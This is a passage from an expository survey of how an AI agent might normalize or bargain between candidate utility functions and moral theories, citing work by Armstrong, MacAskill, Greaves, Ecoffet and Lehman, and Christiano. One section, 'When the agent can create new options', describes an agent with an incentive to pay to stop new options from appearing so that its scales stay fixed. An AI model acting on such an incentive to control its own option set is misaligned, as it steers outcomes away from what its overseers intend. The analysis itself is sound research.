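When only A and B are available, the two candidates assign the same values, 1 and 0, in opposite order. Armstrong (2017), in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, points out that all the rules agree in such cases. He redescribes the agent as having a single utility function and ordinary factual uncertainty about which option has which effects. This redescription works only if the two candidates are equally strong, which their preferences do not show. In any case, adding C breaks the symmetry.

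The axioms that support the range rule do not determine which options to use. If a planner must ignore preferences about unavailable options, the axioms of Peitler and Schlag lead to the range rule over the available options. If the planner must instead rank A and B the same way whatever else is available, they lead to the range rule over all possible options. In both versions, adding an option makes no difference if everyone finds it no better than the best of the others and no worse than the worst. C fails this condition on candidate 1. Peitler and Schlag also warn that a planner who can pick the relevant options by hand can justify nearly any decision, as C and D illustrate.

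### One decision at a time, or all of them together?

Following Amartya Sen, philosophers call a rule narrow if it normalizes the candidates separately for each decision, using only the options available there. A broad rule normalizes them once, over all the decisions the agent might face. Lockhart's version of the range rule was narrow.

Narrow rules can make an agent's choices go round in a circle. The proof in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* uses three candidates:

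| | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate R | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Candidate S | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Candidate T | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, a narrow rule scales every candidate's gap between them to the same size. The agent then takes the option favoured by the candidates with more credence in total. It chooses B over A, because R and T favour B and have 70% of the credence. It chooses C over B, also with 70%, and A over C with 60%. All the statistical rules give this result, because with two options they all equalize the same gap. A broad rule normalizes once over all three options, which gives the candidates equal scales, so the agent always ranks C first (1.1), then B (1.0), then A (0.9).

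Someone might exploit the agent's circular preferences by charging it a little for each swap. MacAskill and colleagues doubt this, citing Arif Ahmed's work on why agents with such preferences need not be exploitable. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that Ahmed's defence fails if the agent reasons backwards even a little from its later choices.

Narrow rules also erase differences in stakes. Whether to tell a particular lie may matter little under utilitarianism and a great deal under Kantianism, but a narrow rule gives both theories the same spread in that decision. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider this an even better reason than the circle to prefer broad rules. In their book of the same year, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer narrow rules. They normalize only theories that cannot be compared, so they see no real difference in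 stakes to erase.

But each theory implies that some decisions matter more than others, and an agent that ignores this can do worse on every theory at once. Gustafsson describes an agent with equal credence in two theories that is about to read a new argument, which will shift its credences to 60–40 in favour of one of them. It must then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the theory the argument favoured and 1 on the other. With two options, a narrow rule always selects the one that the likelier theory prefers, so the agent takes the risky option whichever theory the argument favours. If the first theory is right, the argument has a 60% chance of favouring it, so this policy is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory, while always playing safe is worth 4. The same is true of the second theory.

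This objection does not depend on comparing theories, so the reply of MacAskill and colleagues does not answer it. Using a single scale for both possible decisions would solve the problem. Because the case is symmetrical, the agent would give the theories equal scales, and the safe option would win by 4 to 3.4. Gustafsson rejects this solution because the agent's choice would depend partly on options it no longer has, which it would have had if the argument had favoured the other theory. That seems a smaller fault than a certain loss in expected value on every theory.

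### How much should each option count?

A broad rule that covers all possible options runs into infinities. Total utilitarianism is unbounded, so it has no best option and no finite range. It can still have a finite variance if a measure gives very good and very bad options small enough weights. MacAskill and colleagues compare a measure to the areas of regions within a shape with a total area of 1. For example, if options come in steps and each step doubles the value, the weight must shrink by more than a factor of four per step.

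The weights could be the agent's current credences about which options it will face. The weights and the scales would then change as the agent learned more, which causes trouble. Suppose the agent with candidates 1 and 2 has to reserve A or B on Monday. It normalizes by each candidate's expected range over the decisions it might face, and thinks that C will be available in 10% of them. Candidate 1's expected range is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, and candidate 2's is 1. The agent reserves B, because 0.45 is more than 0.55/1.9, or about 0.29.

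On Tuesday it learns that C will never be available. Both ranges are now 1, so the agent prefers A by 0.10 and will accept a loss of 0.05 on both candidates to switch. It ends up 0.05 worse off on both candidates than if it had reserved A on Monday, even though it has since learned nothing about A or B, or about which candidate is right. This can happen even when C is unlikely, because the agent reserves B whenever it gives C a chance above about 2.5%.

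MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore suggest using the agent's fundamental prior, meaning its credences before any evidence, which never change. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* worries, conversely, that someone could rig the result in favour of one moral theory by including impossible outcomes that are extremely good or bad according to another. But the commenter also sees the argument for a fixed scale, which is that an agent that combines its candidate utility functions before it knows what is possible should not change the combination when it finds out.

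Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on what she believed before she had any evidence. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that on some views of probability, a person's prior is a brute psychological fact. A program's designer has to choose the prior over options. That has much the same effect as choosing the scales by hand, which the designer may have adopted a normalization rule to avoid.

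Broad rules are also hard to apply. To evaluate one action, the agent needs to know roughly where that action falls among all the options the agent could ever have had. In Sophie's case, the answer under the variance rule depended on exactly how rare the extreme options were. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that they are describing which choices are correct, not a procedure for making them. MacAskill and colleagues count the difficulty as one of their two main reasons for preferring narrow rules. The difficulty is serious for a program because its designer needs a procedure.

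### Duplicates, negations and the colour of ink

Armstrong compared most of the rules by testing whether the scales are affected by changes that should not matter, such as adding a duplicate option. Suppose candidate 1, with a credence of 0.52, assigns 1 to option A and 0 to options B and C. Candidate 2, with a credence of 0.48, assigns 1 to B and 0 to A and C. Under the variance rule, with all options weighted equally, both candidates have a standard deviation of 0.47, so the agent chooses A.

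Adding an option A′ with the same value as A on both candidates raises candidate 1's standard deviation to 0.50 and lowers candidate 2's to 0.43. A's normalized advantage on candidate 1 is now 0.52/0.50 = 1.04, and B's on candidate 2 is 0.48/0.43 = 1.11. The agent switches from A to B because a copy of A became available.

A measure solves part of this problem. If someone redescribes A as two options, such as pressing a button with the left hand and pressing it with the right, each gets half of A's weight and the scales stay the same. But Gustafsson points out that a measure does not help a narrow rule when the copy A′ is a new option rather than a redescription of A, because A and A′ together have more prior weight than A alone. A broad rule with a fixed prior avoids this because its scales do not depend on which options are available.

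Another test is that multiplying a candidate's utilities by −1, which reverses all its preferences, should not change its scale. Max-mean and mean-min fail this test, as the Top-Heavy and Bottom-Heavy theories showed.

The remaining test concerns details that don't affect utility under any candidate, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. Armstrong takes the options to be whole policies, which specify what the agent will do in every situation. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have to judge a garden or a written proposal. Only judgments of gardens affect utility under candidate 1, and only judgments of proposals do under candidate 2. In each case, the utilities of the possible judgments have a standard deviation of 1. Since each task has a probability of one half, the expected utilities of the policies have a standard deviation of 0.5 under both candidates.

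Then the agent notices that proposals come in ten colours of ink, all equally common, and lists a separate judgment for each colour. A random policy now contains ten independent judgments about proposals, some good and some bad, which largely average out. Candidate 2's standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.16, so the variance rule multiplies its utilities by an extra 3.2. If the agent later faces a decision on which the candidates conflict, candidate 2 will have more than three times its former influence because the agent listed judgments separately by ink colour.

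If proposals were the agent's only task, the ink would reduce every candidate's standard deviation by the same factor and the relative scales would not change. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* separates these two cases into a weak and a strong condition, and variance meets only the weak one. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong's later post, tests only a case with other tasks and reports that variance fails. The two posts are therefore consistent. The table gives the results when every policy has equal weight:

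| Rule | Negated utilities | Duplicated options | Irrelevant detail, no other tasks | Irrelevant detail, other tasks too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Max-mean | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Mean-min | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variance | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Mean absolute difference | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Median deviation | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

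Armstrong did not test median deviation, but the same calculations show that it does no better than mean absolute difference.

Range passes all of Armstrong's tests because it depends only on a candidate's best and worst options. Adding a duplicate changes neither, and negation swaps them. The best policy makes the best judgment for every colour of ink, so its value doesn't depend on how many colours the agent distinguishes. Range fails in Sophie's case because it depends only on those two options. Armstrong's tests also don't include adding an option worse than all the others, like C, which is the change range is most vulnerable to.

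A rule that treats the options symmetrically cannot also guarantee that removing one option leaves the comparison between the others unchanged. Suppose there are two equally likely candidates. One values A, a compromise and B at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.9 and 1. Swapping A and B turns one candidate into the other, so a symmetrical rule must give them equal scales, and the compromise beats A by 0.9 to 0.5. If B is removed, one candidate favours A, the other favours the compromise, and nothing else distinguishes them. A symmetrical rule must then rank A and the compromise equally, even though the compromise won when B was included.

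Variance fails on irrelevant details because it is computed over whole policies. Armstrong considers this a big worry, since an agent can always find more such details. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would instead compute the variance within each decision and average the results, weighting each by the probability of its decision. Proposals then contribute 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 to candidate 2's average before the agent notices the ink, and 10 × 1/20 × 1 = 1/2 afterwards, so noticing the ink changes nothing. With this approach and a fixed prior, variance does almost as well as range on Armstrong's tests.

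### Estimating the spread from a sample

An agent with many possible actions cannot list all its policies. With ten actions in each of a hundred situations, it has 10^100 of them. A commenter on Armstrong's later post adds that an adversary could exploit a rule that relies on such a list. The commenter would prefer a rule that the agent can apply by sampling, and thinks some form of variance is probably best.

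If a candidate's utilities follow a bell curve, a sample of 1,000 options usually gives their standard deviation to within 2 or 3%. The sample's range, however, keeps growing, from about 5 standard deviations for 100 options to almost 10 for a million. If a second candidate sorts all options into two groups, its range stops growing after a few draws. An agent that normalized by the sampled range would therefore change the relative scale of the two candidates by a factor of about two if it sampled a million options instead of 100.

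A sample of options gives a poor estimate of variance when the spread comes from very rare options. If one option in a million reaches a utilitarian limit, a sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of containing such an option. The agent will nearly always underestimate the standard deviation and so give the utilitarian candidate too large a scale.

The agent must also decide what to sample from. Another suggestion in the same discussion amounts to sampling the choices of Armstrong's random dictator, which follows one candidate picked with probability equal to its credence. In the example with A, B and C, the agent would sample A 55% of the time, B 45% and C never, so C would have no effect on the scales and A would win. With only two candidates, normalizing by standard deviation would also give both the same gap between A and B, which would avoid the squared odds that the random dictator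 produced with max-mean.

However, each candidate's scale now depends on the other candidates. Suppose the agent moves 1% of its credence to a third candidate that assigns equal utility to A and B and higher utility to C. The agent now samples C 1% of the time, which raises candidate 1's standard deviation from 0.50 to 1.07 but leaves candidate 2's at about 0.50. As a result, the agent chooses B over A, even though the added candidate assigns them equal utility.

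### When the agent can create new options

An agent that normalizes over its available options has a reason to control which options it will have. While only A and B exist, A is ahead by 0.10, and the agent can foresee that it would choose B if C appeared. On its present scales, it should accept a loss of up to 0.10 to stop anyone from making C possible, although it would never choose C. It could also commit itself to A in advance. Someone who prefers B has a reason to add an option like C, and could do so by building a machine that does something horrible by candidate 1's standards and giving the agent the controls.

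A fixed prior removes these incentives, because inventing an option does not change the weight it had from the start. But the prior must then cover options that nobody has thought of. If the agent invents C and its prior gave no weight to anything like it, the agent can keep its scales, which then reflect only what its designer imagined, or revise them and risk paying to undo its own choices, as it did on Tuesday. Keeping the scales seems safer for an agent that will invent many options. Poor scales can still lead to bad choices, but other people cannot shift them by adding options, and the agent will not pay to reverse a decision merely because its options have changed.

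## Can the agent compromise without comparing the candidates?

A normalization rule gives the candidates a common scale so that the agent can add up their utilities. Bargaining and voting theory offer ways to combine candidates without such a scale, because they deal with disputes between people whose utilities nobody can compare. The agent treats its candidates as parties that negotiate or vote, and gives more power to those in which it has higher credence.

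### Multiplying gains instead of adding them

John Nash published the best-known bargaining rule in 1950, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply a version of it to moral theories. The agent chooses the option x with the largest value of

**Πᵢ [uᵢ(x) − dᵢ]^pᵢ**

The symbol Π means that the agent multiplies the terms for all candidates. As before, uᵢ(x) is the value of x on candidate i and pᵢ is the agent's credence in that candidate. The new quantity, dᵢ, is the value on candidate i of a fallback point, which represents the outcome if the parties fail to agree. The agent considers only options that are at least as good as the fallback on every candidate.

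The ranking of options doesn't depend on the candidates' scales. Multiplying candidate i's utilities by a also multiplies dᵢ by a, so the product for every option changes by the same factor, a^pᵢ. The ranking doesn't depend on zero points either, because subtracting dᵢ removes them. Listing one candidate as two identical copies also leaves the ranking unchanged, because the copies' exponents add up to the original credence.

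Suppose an agent with credences of 60% and 40% has $100 to divide between two projects. The first has value only on candidate 1 and the second only on candidate 2, and each dollar spent on a project adds the same value. An averaging agent gives everything to one project, and which one depends on the candidates' scales. If the fallback is to spend nothing, Nash's rule maximizes x^0.6 × (100 − x)^0.4, where x is the number of dollars spent on the first project, so the agent spends $60 on the first and $40 on the second.

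Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) say in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars roughly in proportion to their credences. They argue that no earlier account of moral uncertainty supports this practice, and develop a bargaining approach that does. Nash's rule supports it only in special cases. For example, if the second project's value rose with the square root of spending, the rule would divide the money 75–25, not in proportion to credence.

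The rule also limits fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt let the agent choose lotteries over its options. They consider a case with two options, two candidates that disagree about which is better, and a fallback that gives each candidate its worse option. They prove that the rule then selects a lottery in which the probability of each candidate's preferred option equals the agent's credence in that candidate. An averaging agent with a credence of one in a trillion in exponential utilitarianism would create ten thousand people instead of one. An agent with the same credence that follows Nash's rule would do so with a probability of one in a trillion.

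Small probabilities add up if the agent runs a new lottery for every decision. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, make this objection to random methods in general. They imagine an agent with 0.1% credence in a theory that favours shutting down the internet forever. If the agent follows that theory with 0.1% probability at each decision, there is a 63% chance that it will have shut down the internet after 1,000 decisions.

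### Where does the fallback point come from?

When two companies negotiate, there is usually a fact about what each will do if the talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so the agent has to choose a fallback some other way. The choice greatly affects the split. If the fallback in the funding example already gives $50 to the second project, the two sides bargain only over the other $50. The first project then gets $30 and the second gets $70, even though the first candidate is still more likely.

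Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several fallbacks. One is the value, on each candidate, of the worst option available by that candidate's ranking. This makes the result depend on the option set, as normalization did. In the earlier example, the agent has credences of 55% and 45% in the two candidates, A is worth 1 and 0 on them, and B is worth 0 and 1. With only these options, the agent chooses A with a probability of 55%. If option C, worth −9 and 0, is added, the fallback on candidate 1 falls from 0 to −9. B then counts as a gain of 9 on that candidate, so the agent chooses B for certain.

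The agent could ignore C when it sets the fallback, because A is at least as good as C on both candidates. But C would count again if the agent gave even slight credence to a third candidate that favoured C.

Another suggested fallback is the random dictator's choice. C does not affect it, but it is unclear when several options tie for best under one candidate but differ in value under the others. The agent could also use "doing nothing" as the fallback, but some candidates may assign that a very low utility.

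In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different bargaining rule, which gives every party the same fraction of the largest gain that party could have made. Suppose the credences are equal, the fallback is to spend nothing, and the first project can use at most $50. Nash's rule still divides the $100 equally. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives about $33 to the first project and $67 to the second, so each gets two thirds of its maximum.

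If the first project could use all $100, both rules would divide the money equally. The limit removes only options the agent would not have chosen, so it doesn't change the division under Nash's rule. Kalai and Smorodinsky gave up this property to ensure that a party never loses when its opportunities improve. Their rule also needs no common scale, but like the range rule it depends on each candidate's best option. In its standard form, it treats the parties equally, so an agent with unequal credences would have to modify it.

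### Parliaments and rankings

Bostrom (2009) described a less formal kind of negotiation, which he was developing with Toby Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. The delegates act as if an option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes actually wins. This is meant to keep a bare majority from ignoring everyone else. Bostrom called the model a metaphor and acknowledged that it was under-determined.

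Suppose that A is worth 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, B is worth 0 and 1, and a compromise is worth 0.7 on both. If the delegates don't agree, the fallback is a random dictator, meaning that the vote of one randomly chosen delegate decides. If 60% of the delegates would vote for A and the rest for B, the first group expects 0.6 from the fallback and the second expects 0.4, so both gain by voting for the compromise. If the first group has 80% of the seats, it expects 0.8 and has no reason to accept the compromise.

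In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea and prefer a version with proportional chances voting, where an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. They also use the parliament as a general framework, treating other approaches to moral uncertainty as parliaments with different rules.

Other voting methods use only each candidate's ranking of the options. In the Borda count, an option gets one point from a candidate for every option ranked below it, and the agent weights the points by its credence in that candidate. MacAskill has recommended this method for theories that provide only a ranking. It needs no scale, but it ignores how much better one option is than another under each candidate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider voting inappropriate for theories that do provide this information.

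An agent that uses only each theory's ranking of the options can miss a good compromise, as Susan's choice shows. Giving the whole vial to Anne ranks first on one theory and last on the other, giving it to Charlotte does the reverse, and splitting it ranks second on both. If an option scores one point for each option it beats on a theory, weighted by Susan's credence in that theory, all three options score one point when her credences are equal. If she becomes 51% confident that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, Anne gets the whole vial, although splitting it is almost the best option on both theories. If Susan could also split the vial and spill a little, then with the same 51% credence, splitting it without spilling would beat one more option on each theory and would win by 2 points to 1.53.

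### How the weights return

These methods avoid choosing an exchange rate between the candidates in advance, but their results usually imply one. Call an option efficient if no alternative is better on one candidate without being worse on another. If the agent can choose lotteries, then for every efficient option there are weights, none of them negative, with which that option has the highest weighted sum. (A lottery counts as an option here.) For Nash's rule, the weights are

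**wᵢ = pᵢ / [uᵢ(x\*) − dᵢ]**

where x\* is the option that the rule selects. The implied scale of a candidate is therefore one divided by its gain.

For the same options A, B and the compromise, with credences of 80% and 20% and a fallback worth 0 on both candidates, Nash's rule selects a lottery with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of the compromise. This lottery is worth 0.8 on the first candidate and 0.47 on the second. Dividing each candidate's credence by the lottery's value on it gives weights of 0.8/0.8 = 1 and 0.2/0.47 = 0.43. With these weights, A and the compromise both score 1 and B scores 0.43. The lottery also scores 1, so no option beats it, but a weighted sum would not single it out because A and the compromise score the same.

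An agent that uses Nash's rule and cannot randomize may choose an option that no weighted sum would rank highest. If the compromise were worth only 0.4 on both candidates, Nash's rule would still rank it above A and B, because each of those leaves one candidate with no gain. But any weighted sum would rank A or B above the compromise, and a coin toss between A and B would be worth 0.5 on both candidates.

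Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, makes a similar point without the formula, observing that parliaments and other ways of combining objectives still contain a version of the exchange-rate problem. An implied exchange rate can also change from one decision to the next, which can be costly. Suppose an agent with equal credences faces two decisions. The first matters ten times as much as the second on candidate 1, the second matters ten times as much as the first on candidate 2, and the candidates disagree about both:

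| | Value of getting its way in decision 1 | Value of getting its way in decision 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Candidate 2 | 1 | 10 |

If the agent applies Nash's rule to each decision separately, with the worst options as the fallback, it tosses a coin each time, and the results are worth 5.5 on average under each candidate. Following candidate 1 in the first decision and candidate 2 in the second would be worth 10 under each. The separate coin tosses implicitly treat one unit on candidate 2 as worth ten units on candidate 1 in the first decision, but only a tenth of a unit in the second.

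Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this difficulty the problem of small worlds. Bargaining over all decisions at once solves it, but then the agent must know which decisions it will face, just as it must under a broad normalization rule. In the 2023 working-paper version, they describe bargaining as somewhat less prone to fanaticism than maximizing expected choice-worthiness, but tentatively judge it the worse approach overall.

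### Trolley problems in a gridworld

Ecoffet and Lehman tested voting methods on reinforcement learning agents in small grids that represent versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit a group of people unless someone intervenes. Each agent has fixed credences in two theories. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed. The deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, and treats pushing a man in front of the trolley as worse than redirecting it. The number of people on the main track, X, varies from 1 to 10.

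| Outcome | Utilitarian value | Deontological value |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, and the trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |
| Redirect the trolley towards one person (classic problem) | −1 | −1 |
| Redirect the trolley towards two people (double problem) | −2 | −1 |
| Push a large man onto the track (double problem) | −1 | −4 |
| Trigger "doomsday" (doomsday problem) | −300 | −10 |

Ecoffet and Lehman first show why they do not simply average these numbers. In the classic problem with X at 5, an averaging agent redirects the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 20%. Changing the deontological value of redirecting from −1 to −10 leaves the preferences the same but raises the threshold to 71%.

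Their first alternative is Nash voting, which is named after the Nash equilibrium and is unrelated to Nash's bargaining rule. Each theory has its own neural network and an equal budget of votes for the whole episode. At every step, the networks use part of their budgets to vote for or against each action. The program multiplies each theory's votes by its credence, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Each network learns to vote in the way that gets the best results for its theory.

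If credence multiplied the budgets instead of the votes, the winner could depend on whether the designer listed a theory as one entry or several. Suppose utilitarianism had a budget of 0.6 and deontology had 0.4, and casting v votes used v² of the budget. Utilitarianism could then cast √0.6 ≈ 0.77 votes against √0.4 ≈ 0.63, and would win. If the designer listed deontology as two variants with budgets of 0.2 each, they could cast 2√0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes between them, and deontology would win.

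The second alternative, variance voting, prevents tactical voting. A theory's vote for an action is the total future value the theory assigns to it, given what the agent will actually do afterwards. The program divides these values by their typical spread over the situations the agent meets. This extends the variance rule from single decisions to sequences of actions. Ecoffet and Lehman prove that Nash voting becomes variance voting if votes must reflect a theory's real preferences, each vote uses up its square from the theory's voting budget, and the sequence of situations is fixed.

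In the classic trolley problem, Nash voting ignored the stakes. The theory with more credence always won, whether one person or ten were on the track, because each network used its whole voting budget on its preferred action. Ecoffet and Lehman then gave the agent two trolley problems in a row with a single budget, without revealing how many people the second would involve. The networks saved votes when little was at stake in the first problem, which made the agent somewhat sensitive to the stakes. Variance voting was sensitive to the stakes even in a single problem, because its scales reflect every number of people the agent encounters on the track.

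In the double problem, redirecting the trolley towards two people is a natural compromise between pushing the man and doing nothing. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose it when the networks had trained knowing which theory they would face, because a theory with slightly more credence could outvote the other completely. When they had trained without knowing, it sometimes chose the compromise. Variance voting chose the compromise whenever the credences were fairly close, and more often when X was high.

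In another problem, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the man. Lying without pushing is pointless on the utilitarian theory and wrong on the deontological one, yet agents trained with Q-learning often did it. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates each theory's future value as if that theory would control all later actions. The utilitarian theory won the vote to lie and then lost the vote to push. This became rare when the values were based on what the agent would actually do next, and Ecoffet and Lehman attribute the remaining cases to unstable training.

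Variance voting did worse in the doomsday problem. Neither theory favours doomsday and the agent never chose it, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had redirected the trolley. Doomsday increases the spread of the utilitarian values more than the spread of the deontological values, which weakens the utilitarian vote on the other options. If X is 5 and we compute the variance over this one decision, the credence in utilitarianism needed to redirect the trolley rises from 50% to about 89%. Nash voting gave the same results with and without doomsday.

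Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the agent could delete doomsday, because both theories prefer every other option, but that a third theory with a small credence could bring it back. They connect the difficulty with Arrow's theorem, which implies that variance voting, because it respects unanimous preferences, cannot always ignore irrelevant options. The theorem is about rankings, but Amartya Sen showed that it also holds for utilities without a common scale.

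Environments this small can prove that a method can fail, but not how often it would fail in realistic tasks, where much of the difficulty would lie in working out the values that Ecoffet and Lehman wrote by hand. They also trained each variant only once, and where the results were unstable, they picked the plot that looked most representative to them. Nash voting never stabilized when the agent faced two double problems in a row.

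Variance voting can also fail to settle on a policy, because the agent's behaviour determines which situations count towards the variance. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case with two equally likely theories, where following either one increases its variance. This weakens that theory's vote, so the agent switches to the other, and the cycle repeats.

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) assess designs for such agents using metanormative theory, which studies the general structure of reasons and norms. They argue that a single reward signal can represent only one kind of moral reason, although promises and harms seem to be different kinds, so a separate reward for each value fits better. However, they criticize a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that always satisfies the values in a fixed order of priority. Saving a drowning child matters more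 than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise might matter more than someone's welfare.

This criticism does not apply to variance voting, where a large loss on either theory can outweigh a small one on the other. A fixed order avoids setting a finite exchange rate between values only by letting any loss on the higher-ranked value, however small, outweigh every loss on the lower-ranked one.

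### Do people prefer the sum or the product?

If no argument settles how to compromise, a designer might ask which compromises people find reasonable. For *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people in the United States to advise an imaginary health department. Each participant saw three proposals that would benefit three equally large groups by different amounts, and chose "the best compromise". The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives.

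In one scenario, a proposal cuts the cost of a visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two, while another cuts it by $51 for all three groups. The first has the larger sum, 203 against 153. The second has the larger product, about 133,000 against 10,000. Moore and colleagues used 18 scenarios in which different proposals had the largest sum and the largest product, and 11 in which the same proposal had both. Some participants also saw a bar chart in which area represented the sum, a three-dimensional chart in which volume represented the product, or both.

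| Charts shown | Chose the larger product (rules disagree) | Chose the larger sum (rules disagree) | Chose the proposal both rules favour (rules agree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |

Random guessing would give 33%. The product won even when participants saw only the area chart, which should have favoured the sum. Participants also preferred the product to a sum with a penalty for inequality, whatever the size of the penalty, except where the two rules always agreed. But when the benefits could only be 1, 51 or 101, the two rules disagreed in only 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios, or 0.8%, compared with about 17% when benefits could take any value from 1 to 101.

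The experiments provide little evidence about candidates without a common unit, because every group's benefit was measured in the same unit, whether dollars, minutes, days or years. Participants may have chosen the product because they wanted to be fair to people, or because they thought the first $50 saved matters more than the next $50. Neither reason obviously applies to moral theories. Moore and colleagues also fixed the fallback at a benefit of 1 for each group, so the results don't show which fallback people would find reasonable.

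### Leaving the weights open

An agent could also act without settling on any weights. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes how Levi's rule for vague theories applies to conflicting values. The rule permits any action that is best under at least one weighting. If several actions remain, the agent chooses among them using second-order values, such as caution, and repeats the procedure if those values conflict too.

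This rules out more than the actions that another action beats on every candidate. If there are two candidates, action A could be worth 1 on the first and 0 on the second, B could be worth 0 and 1, and C could be worth 0.4 on both. Neither A nor B beats C on both candidates. But under any weights that add up to one, either A or B scores at least 0.5 and C scores only 0.4, so the agent can reject C. If C were worth 0.7 on both, the agent could not reject any of the three.

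Leaving the scales unlimited also makes the credences irrelevant, because a candidate with 1% credence can have as much weight as one with 99% if its scale is large enough. Credences matter again if the agent can limit the scales, and a rough limit is enough for some choices, such as Susan's.

An agent with open weights can also make a series of permissible choices that together form a bad plan. In the example with two decisions, it may follow candidate 2 in the first and candidate 1 in the second. Each choice is the best under some weights, but together they score only 1 on each candidate, when the agent could have scored 10 on each. To avoid this, it has to apply the rule to whole plans.

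London and Mohseni argue that an agent can often do better by clarifying its values than by searching for weights. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange, until they realize that one needs the seeds and the other the rind. This works only if clarifying the values reveals an option that both can accept, and some conflicts have none.

Eckersley recommends uncertain objectives because of impossibility theorems about the value of populations. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that several principles most people find compelling cannot all be true, because together they rank populations in a circle. Any complete ranking therefore violates at least one of the principles. If the agent spreads its credence over many rankings, the probabilities of violating each principle add up to at least 1. With four principles, at least one has a 25% or higher chance of being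 violated.

Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions should sometimes be uncertain which action is best. Such a system could treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable, or assign a probability to one being better than the other. It could then act only when one action is more likely, by some margin, to be best than any other, and otherwise ask a person.

The drawback is that the agent may often be unable to decide. Eckersley suggests that it could then do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random, look for a clearly better action, treat the remaining actions as equally good, or do research to break the tie, but considers none of these ideal. Doing nothing can also favor one theory. In Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley problems, the deontological theory recommends doing nothing, so an agent that did nothing whenever it was unsure of the weights would act as if that theory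 had all the weight.

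## How do systems that learn or combine rewards set the scales in practice?

Engineers who train agents on learned rewards have to choose scales before they can average or add those rewards. They seldom base the choice on principle. Most standardize each reward by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This applies the variance rule to whatever data the training produces.

### Averaging an ensemble of guesses

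In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play video games and control simulated robots without giving them a reward function. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict their choices by assigning a reward to every step, and the agent maximized the predicted reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

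The team trained several of these predictors, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, so they were equally credible rival guesses about one unknown objective. The program normalized each predictor separately and then averaged them. Otherwise, predictors with a larger spread would have had more influence. Under a noise-based scale, a larger spread would have meant that the person's choices were more predictable, and normalizing discards that information. The loss is probably small here, because all the predictors learned from overlapping samples of the same people's judgments.

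Christiano and colleagues also normalized the agent's reward to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, because the comparisons don't determine what constant should be added to it. Adding 1 to the reward at every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher total. But it can change behaviour if the agent can end a task early, because the agent gets an extra 1 for each step it continues.

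### Planning for the worst plausible reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function only on maps of dirt and grass, and never thinks of lava. Any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the robot's posterior leaves that value open.

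Maximizing expected reward would ignore the robot's uncertainty about lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew a sample of candidates from the posterior and had the robot choose the route whose lowest score on any of them was highest:

**maximize over routes ξ: minᵢ [uᵢ(ξ) − cᵢ]**

Here uᵢ(ξ) is the reward of route ξ under candidate i, and cᵢ is the reward of some reference point under the same candidate. Unlike an averaging agent, a worst-case planner needs cᵢ, because it compares reward levels across candidates.

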